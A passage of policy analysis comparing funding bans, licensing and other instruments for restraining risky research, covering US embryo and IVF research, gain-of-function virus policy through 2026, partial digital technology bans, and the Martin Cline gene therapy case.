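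IVF went ahead in the United States without federal funding. The first American baby conceived this way was born in 1981, and private centres paid for research with patients' fees, donations and other non-federal money. A centre that took no federal money for research on people could also work outside the federal rules that protect them. In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, observed that the moratorium had eliminated "the most direct line of authority" through which the government could influence embryo research and infertility treatment. Cook-Deegan, who quotes this, adds that the government could not even monitor the research it refused to fund.

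Patients had reason to want someone to monitor fertility clinics, because success rates varied considerably and clinics reported them in confusing ways. In 1992 Congress passed a law requiring clinics to report their pregnancy rates for publication in a consumer guide. The law restored some visibility without banning or funding the treatment, though it gave the government little say over what the clinics did.

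Congress restored legal restrictions on fetal research in 1985 and lifted them in 1993 at Clinton's request. NIH then asked a panel how it should fund embryo research. NIH's advisers endorsed the panel's report in December 1994, but within hours Clinton rejected its proposal to let researchers create embryos for study. Congress went further after Republicans won control of it, passing the Dickey-Wicker amendment, a ban included in yearly spending bills. The amendment bars federal money for creating embryos for research and for research that destroys embryos or exposes them to more than a limited risk.

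The funding ban has mostly held. Cook-Deegan found one possible breach by 1997, when the government stopped funding the researcher Mark Hughes because his embryo work might have overlapped with a federal project. But people have argued over what the ban covers. In 1998 scientists first isolated human embryonic stem cells, which can develop into any type of cell. Extracting them usually destroys the embryo, so federal money could not pay for that step. The argument was over later experiments on the same cells, which harm no embryo. President George W. Bush allowed funding for research on cell lines that already existed in 2001, and President Obama extended it in 2009 to new lines from embryos that IVF patients had donated. Herzog and Parson call the distinctions behind these policies artificial and cumbersome.

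A funding ban does not stop all kinds of research equally. Roughly,

share of work stopped = share that relied on public money × share of that for which nobody else will pay

The last term was close to zero for IVF treatment, because couples were willing to pay, but much higher for basic research. Herzog and Parson find that early-stage work on stem cells suffered most, since it was too far from a product to attract investors. Some researchers had to give up promising work, move somewhere with fewer restrictions, or rely on practices of uncertain legality.

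Cook-Deegan points out that Congress knew private research would continue, which complicates what looks like strong support for the view that softer instruments leak. The policy worked if its aim was to spare taxpayers from paying for something many of them thought wrong. It worked badly as a way to protect embryos or patients, and probably left them with less protection than a grant with conditions would have. A criminal ban would have leaked less, but one drafted in 1974 might well have covered IVF, through which millions of children have since been born.

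Britain avoided much of this problem by licensing. A 1990 law set limits, such as a ban on keeping a research embryo for more than 14 days, and created an authority that licenses clinics and laboratories however they are funded. The authority can therefore inspect the kind of private work that the American government could not monitor.

### Gain-of-function research on viruses

Much of virologists' work in the United States depends on federal grants, and they have no paying patients to replace that money. Withdrawing it should therefore stop more research than it would in a field that earns income from patients.

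| Episode | What it covered | Whom it reached | Projects stopped | How to get an exemption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pause, 2012–13 | Making H5N1 flu more transmissible in mammals | The 39 researchers who signed, and anyone who followed them | No official count | None; the researchers decided when to resume |
| Funding pause, 2014–17 | Making flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or transmissible in mammals | Federally funded researchers; the government asked others to join | 21 | The agency's head could declare a project urgent |
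| Executive order, May 2025 | Seven kinds of change to any infectious agent or toxin, if the consequences for society could be significant | Federally funded researchers and their institutions | 40 | The agency's head reported it to the White House science office for review |
| Policy of July 2026 | Seven prohibited kinds of research, with reviews of other risky work | The same | The 40 stay suspended | An independent board assesses projects that may be covered |

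The government expected the pause that began in October 2014 to last about a year, but it lasted more than three. The head of an agency could exempt a project urgently necessary for public health or national security. Critics had complained that the pause threatened work on seasonal flu vaccines and on MERS, which was then causing an epidemic. When the pause ended in December 2017, the NIH director, Francis Collins, said that it had halted 21 projects and that ten of them had later gone ahead under exemptions, five on flu and five on MERS. The exemptions therefore worked as intended, but if almost half of the projects were urgent, the pause had probably covered too much, unless the test for urgency was too easy to pass.

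A review panel at the health department then took over. It saw only a few projects in its first years, partly because the agency that wanted to fund an experiment also decided whether to send the proposal to the panel.

President Trump's order of May 2025 is much broader than the 2014 pause, because it doesn't name particular viruses. The White House text covers research that could have "significant societal consequences" and that seeks or achieves any of these results:

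- making an agent or toxin more harmful
- disrupting immunity or making a vaccine less effective
- making it resist drugs or other treatment, or escape detection
- making it more stable or easier to spread
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects
- making people more susceptible to it
- recreating an agent that is extinct or eradicated

Two days later NIH announced that it would no longer accept applications for such research, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. On 18 June it gave institutions until 30 June to review all their projects (Elliott 2025), though a university may have hundreds of grants.

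About half of the 40 suspended projects concerned tuberculosis, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). This is odd for a policy aimed at preventing pandemics, since tuberculosis spreads slowly and doctors can treat it. The policy's clause on drug resistance may explain it, because researchers often grow resistant bacteria to learn how a drug works. The government also stopped some research on antibodies.

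The order gave the White House science office 120 days to write a lasting policy, but the office took almost fifteen months. NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, announced the result on 28 July 2026 as the first "explicit prohibition" of its kind by the federal government, according to *NIH Announces Policy to Prohibit Gain-of-Function Research* (Salgado, 2026). The government will no longer fund seven kinds of experiment, including those that might help a pathogen spread or evade the immune system, and it will not fund mirror life. Researchers and universities must identify other work that could do serious harm and weigh its risks and benefits before applying for funding. An independent board will assess doubtful projects, so agencies will no longer judge their own. Agencies had 120 days, until late November, to publish detailed guidance.

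Even some supporters of tighter rules dislike the wording. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long argued for stricter oversight, told 虎嗅网's source that the policy could be too loose or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, thinks it will discourage all research into infectious disease. Both criticisms are plausible, because scientists often can't tell in advance whether an experiment will make a microbe more dangerous.

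Funding conditions also reach further than they did in 2014. Each new life-science grant must include a term stating that a researcher's violation may count as the employer's. The employer could then lose its current federal funding immediately and be ineligible for new life-science grants for up to five years. Recipients must certify that they take no part in non-compliant research of this kind abroad. The order also makes compliance "material" to the government's payments, which could expose a violator to a lawsuit under the False Claims Act, the main law against defrauding the government. A university with large federal grants therefore has a strong reason to monitor its privately funded virologists too.

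These rules do not cover companies that take no federal money. The White House order set a 180-day deadline for a strategy on research without federal funding, and for a draft law if existing powers were too weak. The 2026 policy still left private work to future legislation.

People who want a law are right that a gap exists, but it is much smaller than the one in IVF. The tuberculosis projects are a good reason not to fill it by criminalising what the present wording covers. An official can end a mistaken suspension with a letter, while a scientist facing prosecution would have to wait for a court or Congress. A licence for the riskiest experiments, whoever pays for them, seems better than a funding rule alone or a criminal ban.

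### Digital bans that are not complete

Iglesias Keller and Appelman (2026), in *An anatomy of digital technology bans*, observe that calls to ban digital technologies have gained ground in liberal democracies, but that the measures called bans are rarely complete prohibitions. They treat bans mainly as regulatory discourse, meaning the narratives, justifications and disputes that shape regulation. They distinguish three types: geopolitical measures, measures to protect vulnerable populations, and public interest bans.

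TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app, is the obvious example of the geopolitical type. *Governing Chinese technologies* compares the different measures that the United States, Britain, Australia and the European Union have taken against it. Britain and Australia removed the app from government devices but let citizens keep it. The United States went further with a 2024 law that threatened to bar TikTok from app stores unless its owner sold the app's American business.

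Australia's age limit for social media fits the second type. Since December 2025, large platforms have had to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from holding accounts. The law penalises the companies, not the children, who can still watch some material without logging in. City bans on facial recognition, which usually apply only to the city's own departments, seem to fit the third type.

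Iglesias Keller and Appelman argue that bans communicate authority, sovereignty and democratic control over technology. This helps explain why politicians use a word as strong as "ban" for a rule about office telephones. But their typology classifies the reasons people give for bans, and two bans with the same justification can use different instruments. Predicting what a ban will do still requires knowing whether it is a procurement rule, a duty on companies or an order to block a service.

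Brazil came much closer to a complete ban in 2024, when a Supreme Court judge had the social network X blocked nationwide for almost six weeks and threatened to fine people who circumvented the block. *The Partisan Effects of Social Media Bans* studied politically engaged users before and after the ban. Conservatives who were not aligned with the government were more likely to circumvent it, and links to right-leaning news sites became much more common on X. These effects persisted after the ban ended. Less political users may have behaved differently, but the study shows that even a small amount of circumvention can matter, because the people who ignore a ban are not a random sample.

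Italy's data protection authority used a ban to negotiate changes to ChatGPT. It blocked the service in the spring of 2023 and let it return about four weeks later, after OpenAI had changed how it informed users and handled their data. An article in Lawfare argues that American policymakers too often consider only banning a risky foreign technology or doing nothing, and that they need a range of responses in between.

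### Combining instruments

A funding ban works better alongside a duty to report, because privately funded work then stays visible. Congress added such a duty for IVF clinics only in 1992, twelve years after the Ethics Advisory Board closed. Controls on materials can also reach laboratories that need no grant, since they may still need to order DNA. If most suppliers want federally funded customers, most will screen orders, and private buyers will face the same checks. Screening won't stop a laboratory that can make its own DNA.

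Liability fails as a restraint when a developer is too poor to pay for the harm, so a government can make insurance a condition of a licence. The insurer then has its own reason to inspect the developer. Patent exclusions add little to the other instruments, except where a company would develop a technology only if it had exclusive rights.

Britain's law on embryos shows how to combine a statute with flexible rules. Parliament forbids a few things outright, and the licensing authority decides the rest case by case. This keeps most unpredictable developments out of the criminal law, but the frozen sperm case shows that even a fairly careful statute can go wrong.

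Someone can be punished through loss of reputation and funding even when no criminal law applies. In July 1980 Martin Cline, a physician at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), put recombinant DNA into patients in Israel and Italy with an inherited blood disease. UCLA's ethics board had been considering his proposal for 14 months, and rejected it the day after he finished. Cline resigned as head of his department and lost several grants. For three years he had to attach the investigators' report on his conduct to applications for certain kinds of funding. Cook-Deegan considers the punishment swift and fair, though it came too late to protect the patients.

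Overlapping rules had also made Cline's proposal worse. It needed approval from both the ethics board and a committee on recombinant DNA, and each at first deferred to the other. To avoid the DNA committee, Cline and his colleagues offered to cut the DNA into fragments so that it would no longer count as recombinant. Cook-Deegan judges this change arguably more dangerous and less likely to help the patients. Cline then used intact recombinant DNA after telling the patients he would not. NIH's existing national committee on recombinant DNA later began to review gene therapy proposals in public, and it had considered 149 by December 1996.
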